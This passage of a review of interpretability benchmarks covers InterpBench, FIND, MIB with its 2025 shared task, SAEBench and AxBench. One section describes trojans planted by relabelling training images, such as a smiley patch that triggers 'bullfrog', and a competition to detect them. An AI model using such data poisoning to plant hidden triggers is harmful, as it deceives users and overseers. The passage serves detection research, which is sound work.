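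Gupta and colleagues conceded that even these circuits may not be entirely correct. Parts outside the circuit had almost no effect when the team replaced their activations with averages or with values from another input, but some had large effects when the replacement values were zeros. In one model, zeroing a typical outside part changed the output 75% of the time. However, they also noted that many researchers consider zeros an unreliable test.

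They then compared five methods. ACDC clearly beat the original form of subnetwork probing, whereas the earlier comparison had been much less conclusive. Edge attribution patching did poorly. To save time, it doesn't cut edges one by one but estimates the effect of cutting each edge from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. A version that averages gradients over several points did about as well as ACDC.

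The poor result may be partly an artefact of these models' very small gradients, which would handicap a gradient method. The gradients were possibly that small because the researchers had trained the models to perfection, and an ordinary model would not necessarily have the same problem.

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, found that the benchmark is also less varied than it looks. They trained a graph neural network on the known circuits of some models to predict the circuits of others. To keep near-copies out of the test set, they excluded 48 of the 86 models, whose circuits duplicated those of eight others. They also excluded one model because its released version was defective. Their method reached a median AUROC of 0.946 on 16 unseen models, and they limited their conclusions to models of this type. When they tried to add 30 more programs, 21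 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour. A benchmark built this way contains only mechanisms that the training can install, which may favour simpler ones.

### Planted flaws in image classifiers

A method can also be useful without recovering a whole circuit, for instance by helping someone find a fault. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier by altering or relabelling a small fraction of the training images. A trojan is a flaw that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when its input contains a trigger. A smiley-face patch made the network label an image "bullfrog" 96% of the time, and a fork anywhere in a photograph made it label the image "cicada" 31% of the time. Other trojans were triggered by a visual style, such as the texture of jaguar fur.

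The test covered 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model's answer. Even on images that contained the trigger, most of the tools struggled to locate it better than the baseline, a simple edge detector.

Feature synthesis tools, which construct images that provoke a given answer, did better. Casper and colleagues tested nine and showed the results to 1,000 people, who had to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool got people above 50% on average, and none worked for the style trojans. Showing people the output of all nine tools gave the best average, but not by a statistically significant margin.

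The same network became the basis of an open competition, which Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. Entrants had to beat the best earlier result, 49%, by producing images or captions that would help people find the 12 known triggers. Yun and colleagues set a new record with an image generator. A separate challenge was to identify four secret triggers by any means. They turned out to be a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, and there were five entries:

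| Entrant | What the method produced | Secret triggers identified |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | Natural images that fool the network when pasted into others | 1 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Images optimised to produce the wrong answer | 3 |
| Moore and colleagues | A synthesised trigger, captioned and then redrawn by an image generator | 3 |
| Nicolson | A list of words for concepts that influence the answer | 4 |
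| Yun and colleagues | Patches from an image generator trained to fool the network | 4 |

Some of the wrong guesses were reasonable. Nguyen guessed boxing gloves for the trojan that produced "punching bag" and a barrel for the one that produced "drum". The network could have learned those associations from ordinary photographs. Both entrants with perfect scores compared the network with a clean one, which helps separate planted associations from normal ones. Someone looking for an unknown bug in an ordinary model usually has no clean copy to compare it with.

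The competition attracted new methods and produced better results within about a year, which is some evidence that a shared test can speed up work. It did not obviously narrow the range of methods, since the entries differed a lot and each had its own strengths. The style trojans remained unsolved.

### Functions with a known rule

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tests whether AI agents can describe what a component does. It contains more than 2,000 functions meant to resemble parts of trained networks, including equations, operations on text and factual lookups. Some have hidden exceptions, such as a function that gives a country's capital unless the country is in South America. The agent chooses inputs, sees the outputs and writes a description or a program. Because it has no access to weights or activations, FIND tests whether it can describe a function's behavior,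 a common step in interpretability work, but not whether it can recover a mechanism.

For numerical functions, the agent's program had to match the real function closely between −128 and 128. For text operations, it had to reproduce ten test outputs exactly. Schwettmann and colleagues scored descriptions in words by having another language model use each one to pick the function's real behaviour from three options.

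The choice of scoring made a large difference. On text operations, an agent built on GPT-4 succeeded 23% of the time by the exact test and 82% by the description test. Vague or slightly wrong descriptions can pass the description test, and guessing would score about 33% on it. On numerical functions, the agent succeeded 33% of the time. Overall, it failed to describe 48% of functions adequately.

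Part of the problem was that the agent chose its experiments poorly. It tended to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to spiders or *The New York Times*. Giving it a starting list that included two relevant words raised its success at identifying such concepts from 56% to 89%. Current models would probably do much better than the ones tested, but the researchers could distinguish a bad search from a bad explanation because they knew the rule.

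### Whether the results carry over to ordinary models

These tests, and later ones such as SynthSAEBench and language models with planted goals, are appealing because they measure how often a method is wrong. But a planted mechanism may be easier to find than a learned one. Casper and colleagues warned that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, and each InterpBench model performs only one task, while an ordinary language model uses the same parts for many.

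Gupta and colleagues argued that failure is informative, because a method that cannot find a circuit in a tiny, simple model won't find one in a large model. That is often reasonable, but their own models have small gradients, which might make a method fail on them but not on other models. Success is harder to generalise from, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still lists transfer to naturally trained transformers as an open concern.

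There is little evidence on whether results from these models transfer to ordinarily trained networks. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on compiled, InterpBench-style and ordinarily trained versions of 11 tasks, and the results on the ordinary networks resembled the InterpBench-style results more than the compiled ones. The comparison covered only one method on small algorithmic tasks, so it doesn't show whether rankings of methods transfer. ACDC beat subnetwork probing on both InterpBench and the hand-made language circuits, but on two of the three language tasks subnetwork probing did better under a different measure.

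A direct test would rank many methods on constructed models and then on ordinary ones, where researchers would have to use a measure such as faithfulness as a substitute for knowing the mechanism. Geng, Zhang and colleagues examined how far that substitute can be trusted in their paper *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026).

One study started with ten InterpBench circuits and four that researchers had found in ordinary language models. It swapped some components of each circuit for others to make many alternatives of equal size, then compared pairs of alternatives on faithfulness, measured by KL divergence, and on how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. In some pairs, the circuit that matched fewer answers had the higher faithfulness score. When activations were replaced with ones from other prompts, this happened in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on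 the ordinary models and 0.7% to 16.3% on InterpBench. When they were replaced with zeros, it happened in 53.4% of pairs on the dates task.

When the alternatives came from four real discovery methods, including ACDC, the rate on the ordinary models was between 13.2% and 24.4%. Some disagreement is natural, because a small shift in probability can change the top answer, and matching answers doesn't prove that a circuit is the true mechanism. But in the experiment with swapped components, 333 pairs on the ordinary models and 1,138 on InterpBench differed by at least five percentage points in the share of answers they matched.

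Geng and colleagues suspected that replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it, so a circuit may score well because it is robust to that disruption. They selected 100 persistent errors, and when they restored some of the intact model's signals, 96 of the rankings reversed. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, recommends a panel of checks over a single faithfulness score because the choice of ablation can also reverse the ranking of methods.

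## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and its open competition

Most researchers want to explain ordinary models, for which the correct explanation isn't known in advance. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to rank methods on such models. It has two tracks, each with a public leaderboard. In the circuit localization track, a method has to find the parts and connections that carry out a task. In the causal variable localization track, it has to find where a model stores one intermediate result, such as whether to carry a one when adding.

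### Two familiar tasks and two new ones

Both tracks use four tasks:

- **Indirect object identification (IOI).** These are the sentences about Mary and John. The team generated 40,000 of them.
- **Arithmetic.** The model adds or subtracts numbers of up to two digits, as in "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" There are about 75,000 questions in six phrasings.
- **Multiple-choice question answering (MCQA).** The model reads "A box is brown. What color is a box?" and picks the letter next to "brown". The prompt contains the answer, so the task isolates the skill of handling multiple-choice questions. There are only 260 questions.
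- **AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC).** These are real school science questions in the same four-choice format, about 5,000 easy ones and 2,500 hard ones.

Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, which makes new results easy to compare with old ones. They added MCQA and ARC because almost nobody had looked for the mechanisms models use to solve them, so a method that outperforms others on them is less likely to have been tuned to the task for years.

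The models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 Small completes 92% of the IOI sentences correctly but answers only 6% of the MCQA questions correctly. It appears only in the IOI results, because looking for the mechanism behind a skill is pointless if the model lacks that skill. The main circuit results cover 11 combinations of model and task.

Every prompt comes with changed versions, which supply the replacement activations. A changed MCQA question might list the same options in a different order or label them with different letters. Mueller and colleagues fixed these pairs in advance because the changed prompt largely determines what a method tests for. If the changed IOI sentence contains a random third name, for example, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one, which is easier than choosing between Mary and John.

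Researchers develop their methods on public data and upload the results for scoring on a private test set. The private IOI sentences contain names and objects that do not appear in the public training or test data. The private MCQA set has only 50 questions, so small score differences on that task are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### Scoring a method at ten circuit sizes

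The circuit track starts from faithfulness. Let *m* be the model's score for the answer to the original prompt minus its score for the answer to the changed prompt. Then

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where *N* is the full model, *C* is the circuit with everything outside it replaced by activations from the changed prompt, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything replaced.

Suppose the full model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John". With every activation taken from the changed prompt, it scores "Mary" 4 points below "John", so *m*(∅) is −4. A circuit that scores "Mary" 2 points above "John" has a faithfulness of (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means it matches the full model.

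Larger circuits usually find it easier to match the model, so a comparison at one size could favour whichever method suits that size. Mueller and colleagues instead take ten circuits from each method, containing at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges. They plot faithfulness against size, join the points with straight lines and measure two areas:

- The **integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR)** is the area under the curve, ∫ f(C_k) dk, where *k* is the share of edges kept. Higher is better.
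- The **integrated circuit-model distance (CMD)** is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk. Zero is best.

CPR suits a researcher who wants to find the parts that help the model give the right answer. CMD suits one who wants to reproduce the model's behaviour, and so also wants the parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. Earlier studies often mixed these aims.

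If a method's circuits recover none of the model's behaviour until they include the whole model, faithfulness is 0 at every size up to 50% of the edges and then rises in a straight line to 1. The first half of the plot adds 0.5 to CMD and the second half adds a triangle with an area of 0.25, so CMD is 0.75. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75 in the published results, so even half the edges, picked at random, recover little of the behaviour.

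The example also shows that size counts linearly. If the areas had been measured on a logarithmic scale, on which the step from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the step from 10% to 100%, the same useless method would have scored about 0.95. On a linear scale, the spacing of the ten sizes gives them very unequal weights:

| Share of edges kept | Weight in the score |
|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1%, together | 1.4% |
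| 2% and 5%, together | 6% |
| 10% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 25% |

Very small circuits therefore hardly affect the CMD, even though they matter most to someone reading a circuit by hand. The published IOI circuit, for example, contains about 3% of the edges. A method that fails completely below 0.2% of the edges and matches the model from there on has a CMD of 0.0005. If it needs 2% of the edges, its CMD is 0.014. In GPT-2 Small, 0.2% is about 65 edges, which a person could study one by one, and 2% is about 650. A method that needs 10% of the edges, or more than 3,000, still gets 0.07, far better than the 0.75 for random circuits.

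The team also had to define size for methods that select whole components instead of edges. Including a component counts as including all its outgoing edges, and including a tenth of its neurons counts as including a tenth of those edges. This makes the methods comparable, but it puts methods that select whole components at a disadvantage, because each component they keep counts as many edges.

### Why CPR can exceed 1

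A circuit can give the right answer a larger lead than the full model does. In the example above, a circuit that put "Mary" ahead by 8 points would have a faithfulness of 12 / 8 = 1.5. This happens when a circuit leaves out parts of the model that lower the right answer's score. In Miller and colleagues' test, the IOI circuit had similarly scored above 100%.

The overshoot can be very large. One method has a CPR of 3.20 for Gemma-2 on IOI, so its circuits' faithfulness averages more than three times the full model's. Those circuits contain helpful parts but copy the model poorly, and their CMD would have to be at least 2.2. Yet the same method has a CMD of 0.04 on the same task, so the two figures must come from different circuits. A single list of edge scores can produce both, for example if the edges with the largest positive effects are kept for CPR and those with the largest effects of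 either sign are kept for CMD.

CPR also has no known maximum. A researcher who raises it from 2 to 2.4 can't tell whether the best possible score is 2.5 or 10.

### Estimating what each edge does

The most direct way to score an edge is to patch it and see how much *m* changes. In GPT-2 Small this takes about 32,000 runs per prompt, and larger models make it impractical. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, from one run on each prompt and one calculation of gradients. For an activation *a* that becomes *a′* on the changed prompt, the estimated effect is

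(a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

The formula assumes that the gradient, ∂m/∂a, stays the same all the way from *a* to *a′*.

The metric *m* often doesn't change at a constant rate between the two prompts. For example, a single number might go from 4 on the original prompt to 0 on the changed one, with *m* staying the same between 4 and 2 and falling by 3 between 2 and 0. The gradient at the starting point is zero, so attribution patching scores the edge as irrelevant. Integrated gradients, an older technique, averages the gradient over points along the way. The average slope is 0.75, and multiplying it by the distance of 4 gives the correct effect size of 3.

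Mueller and colleagues used five points. One version moves the model's input step by step from the original prompt to the changed one. The other moves each layer's activations in turn, which takes more runs.

The researchers also tested methods that work differently. Uniform gradient sampling learns a mask over the edges to preserve the model's behaviour with as few edges as possible. Information flow routes performs no interventions and includes an edge when what one part of the model writes closely resembles what the next part reads.

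### Which circuit methods did best

The table below gives CMD (lower is better), except in the column for the InterpBench-style model. That column gives AUROC (higher is better) because the model has a known IOI circuit.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Llama | Hard ARC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
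| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| With integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| With integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Whole components, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |

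Mueller and colleagues concluded that edge attribution patching with integrated gradients on the inputs did best overall. Its advantage over plain attribution patching is clearest for Qwen on IOI, where CMD falls from 0.15 to 0.02.

Results on the new tasks were more mixed. For Llama, plain attribution patching beat both integrated-gradient versions on MCQA and the hard ARC questions, and tied for the best score on the easy ones. On IOI, nearly all the strong methods scored within a few hundredths of perfect, so the task did little to distinguish them. A benchmark limited to familiar tasks would have made the advantage of integrated gradients look more general than it is.

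Exact patching came first for GPT-2 on IOI but did badly for Qwen, which is surprising because the other methods approximate it. The team used fewer examples for it because it is slow. It also measures each edge separately, and the effect of removing many edges together can differ from the sum of their individual effects.

The methods ranked differently on the constructed model, whose circuit is known. Exact patching did worse there than random scores. The overall winner came behind plain attribution patching and level with information flow routes, a method that was sometimes worse than random on ordinary models. One model and one task aren't enough to settle which ranking to trust, but the results suggest that the methods that best reproduce a model's behaviour can differ from those that best find the right edges.

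The rules partly explain some of the results. Methods that searched by replacing activations with ones from the changed prompt beat methods that used averages, as the team expected, because the test uses the same kind of replacement. Selecting whole components gave poor CMD scores because of how the rules count edges. On CPR, however, selecting whole components with integrated gradients scored 1.87 for Llama on MCQA, well above the overall winner's 1.05.

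The clear differences between methods led Mueller and colleagues to say that the field had made real progress. MIB documented that progress but did not cause it, because the winning methods were older than the benchmark. Attribution patching dates from 2023, and the version with integrated gradients on the inputs dates from 2024.

### Finding where a model stores a variable

Entrants in the causal variable track start with a simple algorithm the model might be using. For addition, the algorithm adds the last digits, records whether to carry a one, and then adds the tens. Entrants must identify which features in the model's activations hold the carry.

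Mueller and colleagues test the claim with an interchange intervention, which makes the same swap in the algorithm and the model:

1. Start with 17 + 25. The last digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. Take the carry from 30 + 47, where the last digits add up to 7 and the carry is 0.
3. Put that 0 into the first sum. The algorithm now adds 1 and 2 without a carry and answers 32.
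4. Run the language model on 30 + 47 and save the features that supposedly hold the carry. Insert them while it runs on 17 + 25.

If the model also answers 32, the claim passes this trial. If it still answers 42, the features probably don't control the carry. An answer of 64 would suggest that the swap also brought over the number 47. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of trials in which the model and the algorithm give the same answer. The team uses it for every task except IOI, and leaves out prompts that the model gets wrong before any swap.

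For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. The benchmark tells these two variables apart by including pairs of prompts in which both change. For example, the correct option might be fourth and labelled D in the original prompt, but second and labelled R in the changed one. Swapping in the position from the changed prompt should make the model answer B, the second letter in the original list, while swapping in the letter should make it answer R.

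This track also includes RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models). Its prompts cover the country, continent and language of cities, such as "Paris is on the continent of". A method must isolate one attribute from the others. If it transfers the country from Tokyo to Paris, the model should answer "Japan" when asked for Paris's country, but still answer "French" when asked for its language.

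### Distributed alignment search and sparse autoencoders

A variable may be spread over several neurons. In this track, a neuron means any single number in an activation. Suppose the model stores the carry in the sum of two neurons and something unrelated in their difference. The neurons have the values 3 and 1 on the original prompt and 5 and 4 on the changed one. Swapping one neuron gives the wrong sum, while swapping both gives the right sum but changes the difference. The right intervention combines the new sum, 9, with the old difference, 2, which gives 5.5 and 3.5.

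Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns to make swaps of this kind. It starts with random directions at right angles to each other in the space of activations, swaps the values along them, and checks the model's answers against the algorithm's. Training then rotates the directions until the answers agree as often as possible.

The other methods start with ready-made units and learn which ones to swap. The units can be neurons, the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most. The simplest baseline swaps the entire activation. These are the accuracies for Llama, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

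| Units swapped | Answer position (MCQA) | Carry (addition) | Continent (RAVEL) | Country (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) |
| Neurons | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) |
| SAE features | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) |
| Principal components | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) |
| Entire activation | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) |

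DAS did best overall, as one might expect of a method trained to find the variable being tested. Comparing SAE features with neurons is fairer, because the same procedure selected both. SAE features did no better than the neurons they were meant to improve on. On the project's website, Mueller and colleagues mention one exception, the continent variable in Gemma-2, where SAE features led by one percentage point in the best layer but were behind on average.

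The SAEs were existing public ones, so better SAEs might have done better. The result also covers only one use of SAEs, and later benchmarks score them on many others. Even so, it is the kind of result a benchmark is supposed to reveal, because a popular method failed to beat its simplest alternative under the same rules.

The carry results are harder to interpret. In Gemma-2, no method exceeded 44% even in its best layer. The methods may have failed to find the carry, or the model may not compute one. Circuit tracing had already shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku did not add by the method taught in school. A low score in this track can therefore result from a fault in the interpretability method or in the proposed algorithm, and the score alone can't show which.

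### Four teams and ten methods

BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, turned MIB into a shared task in 2025. According to the rules in BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task*, entrants had from 14 May to 1 August and could make two submissions a week. They didn't have to cover every model and task.

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one team entered two in the causal variable track. These counts overstate the breadth of the field. The author lists in the report by Arad and colleagues show that one team included four of MIB's creators, two of whom also helped organise the competition. Two other teams shared eight members.

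*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, by Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, combines existing methods into ensembles. The parallel ensemble averages the edge scores from plain attribution patching and both integrated-gradient versions. The sequential ensemble uses one method's scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns a mask. A hybrid averages all four sets of scores. The hybrid raised CPR for GPT-2 on IOI to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the best integrated-gradient version and 2.30 for exact patching. It also had the best CMD for Qwen on MCQA, 0.04.

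Yaniv Nikankin's team worked on the next step, choosing which scored edges to keep. They noticed that an edge could help on some prompts and hurt on others, so they recalculated the scores on repeated random samples of the training data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive effects, and replaced the usual step-by-step selection with an optimisation over the whole circuit. For Llama on IOI, this raised CPR from 2.08 to 2.39. But for Llama on MCQA, CMD was 0.45, far worse than the 0.09 from plain attribution patching.

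The third team, led by Nicolò Brunello, scored complete paths from input to output instead of single edges. On the IOI task, the method did well for GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02, but badly for Qwen, with a CMD of 0.57.

In the causal variable track, Lea Hirlimann's team extended DAS with non-linear featurizers, which can bend the space of activations as well as rotate it. On RAVEL, the simpler of their two methods raised average accuracy on Llama from 75% to 84% for continents and from 58% to 70% for countries. On the carry variable, it performed about the same as DAS (53% against 54%). Arad and colleagues warned that such flexible methods might learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, and called for more controls.

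Arad and colleagues found no clear winner in the circuit track, because the best method depended on the measure. The results are also incomplete. Of the 11 combinations of model and task, Mondorf and colleagues covered three, Nikankin's team nine and Brunello's team three. All three teams tested GPT-2 and Qwen on IOI. Only one team tried the easy ARC questions, with one model, and no team reported results on the hard ARC questions or on the model with a known circuit.

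So the entrants concentrated on the most familiar task, although the benchmark's designers had added new ones to prevent that. The reason may be practical limits rather than a lack of interest. Arad and colleagues pointed to limits on memory, running time and access to computers, and ARC was used only with the larger models. Some entrants may also have had technical trouble, since the change log for the leaderboard's code on Hugging Face, which hosts the leaderboard, records a fix for ARC submissions in the summer of 2025.

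The competition provides some evidence that a common test speeds up work. Within a few months of MIB's release, small teams had beaten several of its best baselines on private data. Most did so by combining or adjusting those baselines, though Brunello's path method was the main exception. An eleven-week competition favours adjustments, since few teams could invent and test a new approach in that time. Nobody measured running time, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from doing more computation.

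### MIB after the competition

The leaderboards stayed open, and researchers continued to use the measures. In mid-2026, Wizwand's *circuit localization* page, which collects scores from papers, listed a newer method, GIM, with a CPR of 2.52 on MCQA and 2.36 on the easy ARC questions. The best scores in the shared-task report were 1.87 and 1.70. If GIM was tested on the same models and data, which the listing doesn't show, it made large gains on both tasks, including the ARC questions that most entrants had skipped.

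Such lists need careful reading. Wizwand's *Circuit localization on Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB)* ranks information flow routes first for Llama on IOI, with a score of 83, which is its CMD of 0.83 multiplied by 100. But a lower CMD is better, and this method did worse than random edges.

For 2026, BlackboxNLP introduced a special track on reproducibility and reliability in its call for papers and did not announce a second MIB competition, although seven of the eight organisers had also run the 2025 shared task. The organisers cited evidence that popular methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random, untrained weights. This concern is more basic than which method ranks first, because a leaderboard can rank methods without showing that any of them can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

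Participants in the accompanying Reproducibility Challenge checked whether a published result of their choice held up when the tests changed, rather than competing for a better score on fixed tests as in the shared task. They tried stronger baselines, other models and tasks, or different measures, or removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The organisers explicitly welcomed negative results.

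MIB does not seem to have become the field's agreed standard. A broad survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes the standards of interpretability research as "still evolving", lists evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems, and proposes its own evaluation framework with five dimensions.

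## Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders and an audit of their reliability

In MIB, SAE features were no better than single neurons for finding where a model stores a variable. By then, researchers had spent about eighteen months improving SAEs, mostly as judged by a measure that doesn't involve locating variables.

### Training an SAE

An SAE rewrites an activation in two steps. Its encoder turns the activation *x*, which in Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B is a list of 2,304 numbers, into a much longer list *h* with one number for each feature. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

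h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves most features inactive. Each feature has its own direction in the decoder's matrix, W_D, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their strengths. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants *b* to make this total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second term is a penalty on using features, equal to the sum of their strengths multiplied by λ. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, 3 and 1, and the SAE rebuilds them as 2.5 and 1 with two features of strengths 2 and 1. If λ is 0.1, the error is 0.25, the penalty is 0.3 and the total is 0.55. A third feature that removed the error would lower the total only if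 its strength were below 2.5.

SAEs are trained without labels for what their features should mean. Researchers hope that representing each activation with only a few features will make those features meaningful. Later designs directly limit how many features are used. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* strongest features for each token, and a BatchTopK SAE applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others.

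### Why researchers ranked SAEs by reconstruction

With no list of a model's true features to check an SAE against, researchers measure the two things that training optimises. Sparsity is the average number of active features per token, called L0. For reconstruction, they can use the error itself or see how well the model still predicts text when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. The second measure is called loss recovered:

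(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's prediction error with its normal activations, H* is the error with the rebuilt activations, and H₀ is the error with the activations set to zero. If these errors are 2, 2.5 and 12, the SAE recovers (12 − 2.5) / (12 − 2), or 95%.

According to *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), most papers on new SAE designs mainly reported whether reconstruction improved at a given L0. This measure takes little compute and needs no labelled data, but an SAE can score well on it without explaining anything. For example, an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could give every possible activation its own feature. It would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, but its features would be no easier to understand than the activations.

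A more realistic problem is feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so a text about pigs should activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. The SAE can activate one fewer feature by building the mammal direction into "pig" and leaving "mammal" inactive when the text is about pigs. Reconstruction stays the same and L0 falls, so the SAE's score improves, but a researcher who relies on the "mammal" feature will miss texts about pigs. Real exceptions can be more arbitrary. For example, a feature for words starting with S might respond to 95% of them and fail on the other 5% for no obvious reason.

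### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen and colleagues responded with eight metrics, grouped under four capabilities, and used them to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs.

- **Reconstruction.** This is the loss recovered at a given L0.
- **Interpretability.** A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description. It then sees 14 new passages, four of which activate the feature, and uses the description to predict which ones do. The score is its accuracy over 1,000 features.
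- **Concept detection.** In sparse probing, researchers pick the few features whose average activity differs most between, say, French and non-French texts, and train a probe on those features alone. A second metric estimates how much absorption occurs in features for the first letters of words.
- **Feature disentanglement.** Four metrics check whether changing one concept leaves others alone. One is RAVEL, which MIB also uses. Another suppresses features linked to dangerous biology and checks whether the model forgets that subject but still answers questions on history and geography.

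The other two disentanglement metrics were new. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a probe trained only on male professors and female nurses, which learns to use gender as well as profession. The researchers remove the SAE features most associated with gender and retest the probe on a balanced set of people. If the probe was right 60% of the time before the removal and 72% after, and a probe trained without the bias scores 90%, the removal closed 12 points of a 30-point gap, so SCR is 0.4.

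Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate probe for each of several classes, such as dentist, architect and attorney. The researchers remove the features that matter most to one probe. If removing the dentist probe's features lowers its accuracy by 20 percentage points and that of the other probes by an average of 2, TPP is the difference, 0.18. Both metrics depend on how many features the researchers remove, so SAEBench reports them for sets of up to 500 features.

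### The design that reconstruction scores undervalued

At ordinary sparsity (roughly 40 to 200 active features), Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations better, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have ranked them above Matryoshka SAEs.

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, reconstructs each activation several times, first with a small part of its dictionary and then with larger parts. The early features therefore have to work without the later ones. This makes a general feature such as "mammal" less likely to stay inactive on pigs, because the smallest part of the dictionary may not contain a more specific feature that covers them.

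When Karvonen and colleagues enlarged the dictionary from about 4,000 features to 65,000, reconstruction and the interpretability of individual features generally improved. But absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka. The researchers suspected that larger dictionaries split concepts into fragments. Matryoshka had no SCR advantage in Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, perhaps because that model represents concepts such as professions less well.

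The SAEBench team chose not to combine the eight metrics into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary. This makes the benchmark less likely than a single leaderboard to push researchers towards one design. But it mainly compares SAEs with each other, and the team acknowledged that other methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks.

### AxBench: detecting a concept and steering towards it

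*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two tasks. The first was detecting whether a text contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The second was steering, which here meant making a model bring the concept into its answer to an unrelated request, usually by adding a direction to its activations.

They tested two layers in each of two Gemma models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the automatic labels on Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, so every concept had an SAE feature that supposedly represented it. The other methods could learn from 144 synthetic examples per concept. The detection test included deliberately confusing texts that used related words in a different sense.

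For steering, a language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the request and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which punishes any weakness. Grades of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a zero on any of them gives zero. The results below are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
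| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means is a very simple method. It averages the activations from texts with the concept, subtracts the average from texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the SAEs on both tasks, but asking the model to mention the concept beat every other method at steering.

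Much of the SAEs' trouble with detection came from bad labels. When Wu and colleagues chose a feature using the training examples instead of its label, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as counting words, but steering did not improve. A direction that detects a concept may be a poor one for producing it. The linear probe showed this more clearly than the SAEs, since it was among the best detectors and one of the worst methods for steering.

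ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced alongside the benchmark, performed best among the steering methods that work on activations. It learns one direction for both detecting a concept and steering with it. The project therefore exposed a weakness in existing methods and offered a better one, although a team that designs both the test and one of the methods tested has an obvious advantage.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later partly defended SAEs in *Steering LLMs?*. They selected and labelled SAE features with a supervised procedure, one that learns from labelled examples, and came close to LoRA's reference score on AxBench. This was a large improvement on the original SAE result, but needing labelled examples removes part of the appeal of SAEs, which can find features without them.

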